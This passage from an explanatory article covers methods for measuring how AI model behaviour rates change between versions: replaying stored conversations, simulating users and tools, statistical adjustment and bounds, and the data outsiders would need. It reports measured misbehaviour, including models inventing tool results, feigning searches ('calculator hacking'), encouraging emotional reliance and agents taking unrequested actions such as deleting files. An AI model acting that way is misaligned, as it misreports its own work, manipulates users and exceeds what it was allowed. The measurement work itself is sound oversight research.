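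The team compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and harassment. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in 7.

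Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was more accurate than an assumption of no change on only 11 of the 20 behaviours. Comparing the forecast with the actual rate is still useful, because it can suggest whether the model or the conversations caused a change. The table shows the rates for three behaviours, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 in real use |
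|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False statements about tools, such as inventing results that a tool never produced, became about three times as common after the release of GPT-5.4. The replay had already shown this increase with conversations from GPT-5.2's users, so a change in users probably didn't cause it. Encouraging emotional reliance also became more common in real use, but GPT-5.4 did it no more often than GPT-5.2 when it answered the old conversations. People may have brought different conversations to GPT-5.4, or the replay may not have reproduced ChatGPT accurately.

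The replay was certainly inaccurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out where such errors came from, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. If $r(X \to Y)$ is the rate when version $X$ answers version $Y$'s conversations, and $R$ is GPT-5.4's rate in real use, then

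$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{R} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{R}$$

The first factor on the right compares the same model in the same test environment on two sets of conversations, so it isolates the effect of the change in conversations. The second factor measures how far the test environment differed from ChatGPT.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That figure is one of the few published estimates of how much a change in conversations can move a rate while the model stays the same. It is small compared with a factor of 21, but most of the 20 behaviours changed by less than a factor of 2.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. New conversations alone therefore can't account for the whole gap in emotional reliance,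 where the real rate was three times the forecast.

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. About 95% of the resulting rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. These estimates are too imprecise to detect most differences between successive versions, but they tended to rank the models in roughly the right order for each behaviour.

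Public prompts also let researchers compare providers whose customers differ. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, so a model used mainly by programmers received the same requests as one used mainly for roleplay. They acknowledge that their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, might favour OpenAI's own models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

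### What a stored conversation leaves out

In a replay, the new version continues conversations that the old version helped to write. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, the old version praises it, and the user asks for a letter to investors. The new version then has to respond to that request. In real use, it might have criticised the plan at the start, and the user might never have asked for the letter. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply per conversation, so they can't observe how a user would have reacted to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts.

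The problem is more serious for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its last one did. If the old version opened one file and the new version tries to open another, the stored record doesn't contain the second file. Running an unreleased model on real systems would solve this, but it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Chat data is a poor substitute. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, errors for the six behaviours most relevant to agents were about 37 times as large as those for the others.

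Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. The team then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. That model chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of them.

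This result is promising, but a simulated tool can give a plausible response that differs from what the real tool would have returned. The sessions came only from OpenAI employees whose code the team could fully reconstruct. The agent could behave quite differently with beginners or in a bank's software.

### Simulated users

To replay a whole conversation, someone has to write the user's side, and developers often use a language model for this. They give it a brief description of a person, such as a 30-year-old man, and have the same simulated person talk to each version. This looks even better than an A/B test, because both versions start with identical users.

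Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the groups don't always stay identical. The language model playing a user fills in whatever the description leaves out, partly from the conversation itself. Suppose a developer compares two health coaches, one of which discusses exercise in technical terms. The model may start to play a serious athlete with that coach and a much less active man with the other. If the second coach gets a higher rating, it may be the better coach, or its simulated client may be easier to please. In the formula for the pooled rate, the shares $w_g$ now depend on the version, which random assignment should prevent.

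The team tested five models, one of them in two forms. In one experiment, simulated people of a given age and sex asked an assistant to recommend a book or a film. The researchers had instructed the assistant to speak either well or badly of a particular title. Afterwards they asked the simulated people about their race, citizenship and politics, which a real person's conversation about a book wouldn't change. For each question, they measured the distance between the two groups' answers:

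$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z \left| P(z \mid \text{assistant 1}) - P(z \mid \text{assistant 2}) \right|$$

where $z$ runs over the possible answers. If 40% of one group and 55% of the other supported one party, and everyone else supported its rival, $D$ would be 0.15.

The groups' answers differed substantially for most models, both in this experiment and in a simulated opinion survey. Chance alone makes $D$ slightly greater than zero, so small values are weak evidence of a real difference. The recommendation experiment also asked whether the person had already heard of the title, which is a poor check because the conversation itself might affect the answer. In the film test, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little difference between the groups. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models are less able to infer what sort of person would be having the conversation.

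Describing the simulated people in more detail often made the groups more alike, but the choice of details mattered. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made some models' groups less alike. Adding answers to questions closely related to the test's subject usually made them more alike, although it had little effect for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. As the descriptions grew, the measured effect of the assistant's instructions changed and then settled, which suggests that part of the original effect had come from the simulated people.

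Two successive versions of a model usually behave much more alike than the assistants in this study, which had opposite instructions. Simulated users may therefore diverge less when a developer compares versions, but the difference the developer is trying to measure will also be smaller.

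## When can statistical adjustment correct for changed users?

A company that released a new version to everyone at once has no experiment comparing it with the old one. Its analysts have logs from before and after the release, and what they know about the users in each period. They can still try to compare similar users from the two periods, but how well this works depends on what the logs record and who had access to each version.

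### Four ways to compare like with like

The simplest method is to report each group's rate under each version in a table. Readers can then see whether the rates for chat users and coding users moved in the same direction. The comparison for chat users is fair if those on the old version resembled those on the new version in everything else that affects the behaviour. But readers can't tell from a table of forty groups whether the new version is better overall, so analysts usually want a single figure as well.

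Reweighting gives both versions the same user mix. In the earlier example of unrequested actions, coding users' share grew from 20% to 60% of sessions. To restore the old mix, an analyst counts each of the new version's chat sessions twice (0.80/0.40) and each coding session as a third of a session (0.20/0.60). The new version's reweighted rate of unrequested actions is 1.64%, the same as the standardised rate.

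A dozen recorded traits produce too many combinations to weight one by one, so analysts use the traits to estimate the probability that a session ran on the new version, called the propensity score. A new-version session with a score of 10% counts ten times, because it represents itself and nine similar sessions on the old version. A new-version session with a score of 1% counts a hundred times, so a few unusual sessions can determine the result.

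Regression with controls estimates the gap between versions among sessions with the same recorded traits. It can work with fewer sessions per group because it assumes a pattern, for example that the new version changes everyone's rate by the same number of points. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too. Anthropic used regressions to compare expert and novice users of Claude Code, controlling for model family among other factors. An analyst comparing versions would instead control for expertise.

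The fourth method follows the same people across the change of version. Let $y_{i0}$ and $y_{i1}$ be person $i$'s failure rates in the month before and the month after. Let $\beta$ be the effect of the new version, $L$ the effect of a month's practice, and $z_{i0}$ and $z_{i1}$ the difficulty of the person's tasks in each month, where each unit of difficulty adds $\gamma$ to the failure rate. Apart from chance,

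$$y_{i1} - y_{i0} = \beta + L + \gamma\,(z_{i1} - z_{i0})$$

A person's stable characteristics, such as profession or temperament, affect both months equally and cancel out, even if nobody recorded them. For this reason, *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) recommends following the same units over time, where the data allow it, instead of comparing different ones.

The effects of practice and changed tasks don't necessarily cancel out, so the change in failure rate recorded in the logs can differ from the new version's effect. Suppose people's failure rate falls from 10% to 9% after the switch. If a month of practice alone would have lowered it by one point, and their tasks stayed the same, the new version made no difference. If they also started to bring harder tasks, which alone would have added two points, the new version lowered the rate by two points.

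An analyst could estimate the effect of practice from people who kept the old version for another month, but those people may learn at a different pace, and after a universal release nobody still uses the old version. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes models in which hidden influences can change over time and affect some people more than others. Such a model would need more than one month of data before the release and one month after. An analyst who follows the same users also learns nothing about newcomers or people who left before the release.

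### When one group never had the new version

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, set out three assumptions behind estimates of this kind. Applied to model versions, they are:

- Each record shows how that user would have fared with that version. This fails if one version name covers several sets of instructions or levels of reasoning.
- The records include everything that influences both which version people use and how often the behaviour occurs.
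- Every kind of user has some chance of using either version. This is the overlap condition.

Launching a new version only to paying users breaks the overlap condition. In the earlier example, the old version showed an unwanted behaviour in 3% of paying users' sessions, 1% of free users' sessions and 1.5% overall, with free users supplying three-quarters of sessions. The new version's rate among paying users is 2%. The pooled rate if everyone had the new version would also depend on its rate among free users, which nobody has measured.

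| Assumed rate for free users on the new version | Pooled rate on the new version | Change from 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | −1.0 points |
| 0.67% | 1.0% | −0.5 points |
| 1% | 1.25% | −0.25 points |
| 2% | 2.0% | +0.5 points |

The rate among paying users fell by one point. A regression that assumes the same fall in points for everyone would estimate a rate of 0% for free users, while one that assumes the same relative fall would estimate 0.67%. Statistical software will produce either estimate without a warning, and we can't tell from the logs which is closer, because no free user has tried the new version.

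The usual response is to report only the result for paying users, whose rate fell from 3% to 2%. Susmann and colleagues object that this no longer answers the original question, and that when users are selected on many traits, it is hard to say whom the result describes. Readers know who paying users are, so limiting the claim to them seems reasonable here, as long as the company says so.

### Missing traits, coarse groups and rare events

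Adjustment can't remove the effect of a trait that nobody recorded. For example, a new version's API users may have less experience with the API than the old version's users, and adjustment can't correct for this if nobody recorded how long each user had been using it.

Even a long list of controls can leave out something important, such as users' expertise. In Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. The gap remained when Anthropic applied the controls described earlier, such as the kind of work and its value. An analyst who compared versions with those controls but no rating of expertise could mistake a more expert group of users for a better model.

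An analyst can use the formula for the mix effect to calculate how large the hidden change would have to be to explain an apparent improvement, then judge whether a change of that size is plausible. With a gap of 11 points between novices and experts, a shift of 18% of these sessions from novices to experts would account for an apparent improvement of 2 points.

Groups can also be too coarse, so that the mix changes inside them. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27%. It rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. An analyst who grouped sessions by kind of work would therefore have compared October's repairs with more valuable, and probably larger, repairs in April. (Anthropic estimated these values from freelance prices and calls them coarse.)

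Finer groups would help with this, but each would contain fewer cases. Suppose an analyst divides 1.5 million conversations by five plans, ten kinds of work, four bands of tenure and three products. The 600 resulting groups would average 2,500 conversations each. A behaviour as rare as the severe reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues measured, at 0.076%, would occur about twice per group on average, before the analyst splits the groups by version.

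An analyst would need about 62,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that a new version had halved such a rate. Doing this separately in twenty groups would take about 2.5 million conversations across both versions. Susmann and colleagues call a shortage of comparable cases a practical failure of overlap. More data can solve this, but it cannot solve a structural failure, in which some people could never have used one of the versions.

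### Adjustment compared with an experiment

The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment that varied how many advertisements its listeners heard. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) compared the experiment's results with estimates from observational methods, which use only differences that arise without an experiment. Those estimates were often biased, and some were in the wrong direction. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the methods included regressions with many controls and comparisons of the same listeners over time.

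Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants expected this kind of bias on their own platforms. People who use a service heavily this week are more likely to still be using it in six months, partly because they have more free time, which the service's records don't show.

Adjustment could work better for a model's behaviour than it did for Pandora, because people's lives may affect how much they listen to the radio more than how often a chatbot flatters them. Biased estimates can also lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop reported that launch decisions based on observational estimates mostly matched those based on long-term results. A company can therefore use such estimates to decide whether to release a version, but they are not enough to support a claim that the version reduced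 some harm by 20%.

### Which groups to adjust for

Even with complete records, an analyst has to decide whether the grouped or the pooled figures answer the question. Simpson's playing-card example showed that an analyst can't decide this from the numbers alone. Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that the right choice depends on what caused what.

The earlier example illustrates his argument. Unrequested actions became rarer in both groups, but the pooled rate rose because the second group, which had higher rates, grew from 20% to 60% of sessions. If the first group is chat users and the second is coding users, and an advertising campaign brought in the coding users, then the rates within each group are the right ones to compare, and the new version is an improvement.

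The same numbers could describe different groups, with the user approving each step in the first and delegating the whole job in the second. The same people use both versions, and they delegate more under the new one because it is more capable. In this case, the release has raised the number of unrequested actions from 20 to about 33 per 1,000 sessions. Comparing the versions at equal levels of delegation will still show a fall, because it leaves out the effect of the extra delegation that the new version caused.

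Pearl makes the same distinction in medicine. A treatment doesn't change patients' sex, so in Simpson's example researchers should compare men with men and women with women. But if a drug works partly by changing blood pressure, comparing only patients who end up with the same blood pressure hides some of its effect.

He also explains why a reversal seems impossible. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the groups. This rule applies if an advertising campaign, rather than the version, brought in the coding users. It doesn't apply if the version itself changed the relative sizes of the groups by leading users to delegate more.

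To choose the groups, Pearl draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Adjusting for a single trait is safe if the version doesn't affect the trait and the trait blocks every route by which something else could influence both the choice of version and the outcome. A user's plan before the release often meets the first condition. It meets the second only if nothing else, such as expertise, both led people to the new version and changed how often the behaviour occurred. If expertise did both and nobody recorded it, neither the pooled nor the grouped figures are right.

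*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains how adding a control variable to a regression can move the estimate away from the effect it is meant to represent. This can happen when the variable is a common result of two causes, because controlling for it can make independent causes correlated. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one coin landed tails and you then see a head, the other must be a tail.

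Ratings could work the same way. If people rate a chat when they are upset or when the model has failed, the rated chats of people who aren't upset will mostly be failures. Distress and failure will seem negatively correlated among rated chats, even if they are unrelated in all chats.

Delegation is hard to adjust for because it can be both a cause and an effect of adopting a new version. People who already delegate a lot may be the first to adopt the version, and using it may then lead them to delegate more. Adjusting for how much people delegated before the release accounts for the earlier difference without removing the version's effect on delegation. A company can do this only for people who were already using its product.

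### Disposition and total harm

Someone studying a model's disposition should compare the versions under equal conditions, including equal delegation. In the delegation example, the new version's disposition has improved because it takes fewer unrequested actions at either level of supervision.

A team that has to clean up after unrequested actions needs the pooled rate, because a standardised rate would describe a user mix that the team doesn't have. It also needs the number of sessions. If use grew from 1 million to 1.5 million sessions a month, the number of sessions with an unrequested action would rise from 20,000 to 49,800. Whether the increase came from advertising, delegation or the model makes no difference to the people whose files the agent deleted.

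The effect of the release lies between these two. It includes the extra delegation that the new version caused, but not the users an unrelated campaign brought in. The pooled comparison gives this effect only if nothing besides the version changed. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a model became safer in the same month that harm from its use more than doubled.

### Comparing people who use the same version

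In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (August 2026), Google's John Tribbia proposed a method for cases where everyone gets a new version at the same time. The method, called a within-version estimator, uses the fact that a model is usually better at some tasks than at others. A programmer mostly experiences a version's coding quality and a novelist mostly its writing quality, even if both use the same version in the same week.

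Each person's exposure to quality is an average over types of task:

$$Q_{iv} = \sum_c w_{ic}\, q_{cv}$$

Here $w_{ic}$ is the share of person $i$'s use that goes to task type $c$, and $q_{cv}$ is the quality of version $v$ at that type, as rated by people. Tribbia fixes the shares at their values from an initial period, because people who moved towards the tasks that a new version did well would otherwise distort the measure. He then subtracts each version's average exposure and tests with a regression whether people with higher exposure are active on more days. The regression includes a separate baseline for each version, which absorbs the effects of advertising and press coverage around the launch.

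The method assumes that no unrecorded trait affects both which tasks people choose and how active they are later. If programmers were becoming more active for other reasons, such as new demands at work, the estimate of the model's effect could include that growth.

Tribbia tested the method only on synthetic data. He simulated 100,000 users over 26 weeks and three versions, with a true effect of 1.0 on active days. The method recovered 81–88% of this effect. After a correction for noise in the task shares, the estimate was 1.017, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.915 to 1.109. With current task shares instead of fixed ones, the method recovered only 62%.

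A regression that followed the same users recovered 69%. Tribbia attributes the shortfall to fitting a straight line to a count of days per week, which can't exceed seven, so the result is weak evidence about same-user comparisons in general. The correction for noise can also make an estimate worse. For session length, where the true effect was 0.40, it moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459.

These results show that the calculation works when its assumption holds, which is much easier to arrange in a simulation than in real use. The method also has a weakness, which is that it relies largely on a lasting difference between programmers and writers, because the gap in their exposure hardly changes when the model improves. In the simulation, quality scores rose from 3.50 to 4.41 for coding and from 2.79 to 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on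 writing would therefore have an exposure 0.43 points higher than someone with the opposite habits before the improvements, and 0.38 points higher after them. Controls for past activity reduce this problem, but real programmers and writers may differ in ways that those controls miss.

The estimator also has a different purpose from most version comparisons, because it measures how quality affects engagement. The baseline for each version absorbs any change that all users share, so the method couldn't detect that a new version flattered everyone twice as often. A developer could still adapt the idea by checking whether incidents rose most among people who usually did the tasks on which the new version had tested worse.

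### Bounds for users who can't be matched

When some users of one version have no match on the other, an analyst can report a range of possible results instead of guessing. Susmann and colleagues combine an estimate for the users who can be matched with the best and worst possible results for everyone else. The width of the range equals the share of users without a match.

Suppose a new version raises the success rate from 70% to 75% among 98% of users. The other 2% also succeeded 70% of the time with the old version but never used the new one. The overall rate with the new version would be 73.5% if they all failed with it and 75.5% if they all succeeded. The improvement is therefore between 3.5 and 5.5 points, so the company can say that success rose even without knowing how the missing 2% would have done.

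The range is much less useful for the paid-only launch. Free users supply 75% of sessions, and their rate on the new version could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%, so the change in the pooled rate could be anywhere from −1 to +74 points. The range is even less useful for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 0.076% of conversations on the old version, then even if the new version never shows it with matched users, we can be sure of an overall improvement only if the unmatched share is below 0.076%.

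A tighter limit on the missing rate gives a more useful range. If free users' rate on the new version can't exceed 2%, twice their old rate, the pooled rate changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 points. If it can't exceed 1.3%, the pooled rate must have fallen. The analyst has to justify the limit, perhaps by running the new version on free users' stored conversations.

An analyst can also treat groups with very few cases as unmatched, which widens the range but makes it depend less on chance. These bounds are still valid only if the records include every trait that matters. Without that assumption, the worst-case range always includes zero, so it can't show which version is better.

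### What outsiders would need

For someone outside the company to make these corrections, the developer would have to publish more than a rate for each version. At a minimum, an outsider would need:

- the number of sessions, and the number with the behaviour, for each version within each combination of product, plan and kind of work;
- users' tenure and level of delegation before the release, in broad bands;
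- the sampling method, the wording of the classifier's instructions, and its error rate on each version;
- the dates of changes to default settings, usage limits, routing and standing instructions;
- for people who used both versions, the change in their rate, next to the change over the same weeks among people who kept the old one.

Combinations of plan and kind of work matter because separate tables of rates by plan and by kind of work don't show whether programming by free users became more common, which may be how the mix changed.

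Privacy rules limit this kind of detail. When Anthropic shared data with outside researchers, it withheld any category, or overlap between categories, that had too few users. It plans to raise the minimums substantially. An earlier Anthropic dataset required at least 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state, according to Baselight, a site that hosts a copy. If a minimum of 100 also applied to conversations with a given behaviour, a behaviour that occurs in 0.076% of a group's conversations would appear in the table only if the group had at least about 130,000 conversations.

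Such minimums can also bias a comparison. If a group had 120 flagged conversations under the old version and 90 under the new one, it would drop out of the new version's table because it had improved, and an outsider who averaged the remaining groups would miss the improvement. An outsider can sometimes work out a missing figure from the total. In Anthropic's example, if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. If two categories were missing, an outsider could work out only their sum.

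A developer could avoid much of this conflict by doing the calculation itself. An outsider would specify the groups and the user mix, and the developer would return the two standardised rates, their margins of error and the share of users without a match. The developer would not have to release figures for any small group. Anthropic's pilot already works somewhat like this: outside researchers write the questions and receive only aggregate answers. But Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that errors from a badly worded question are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations.

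Comparing the same users across model versions would also require research that follows users over time. Each study in the pilot drew its own sample from a single period, partly because separate samples make it harder to identify anyone by combining studies. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it ever supported such research.
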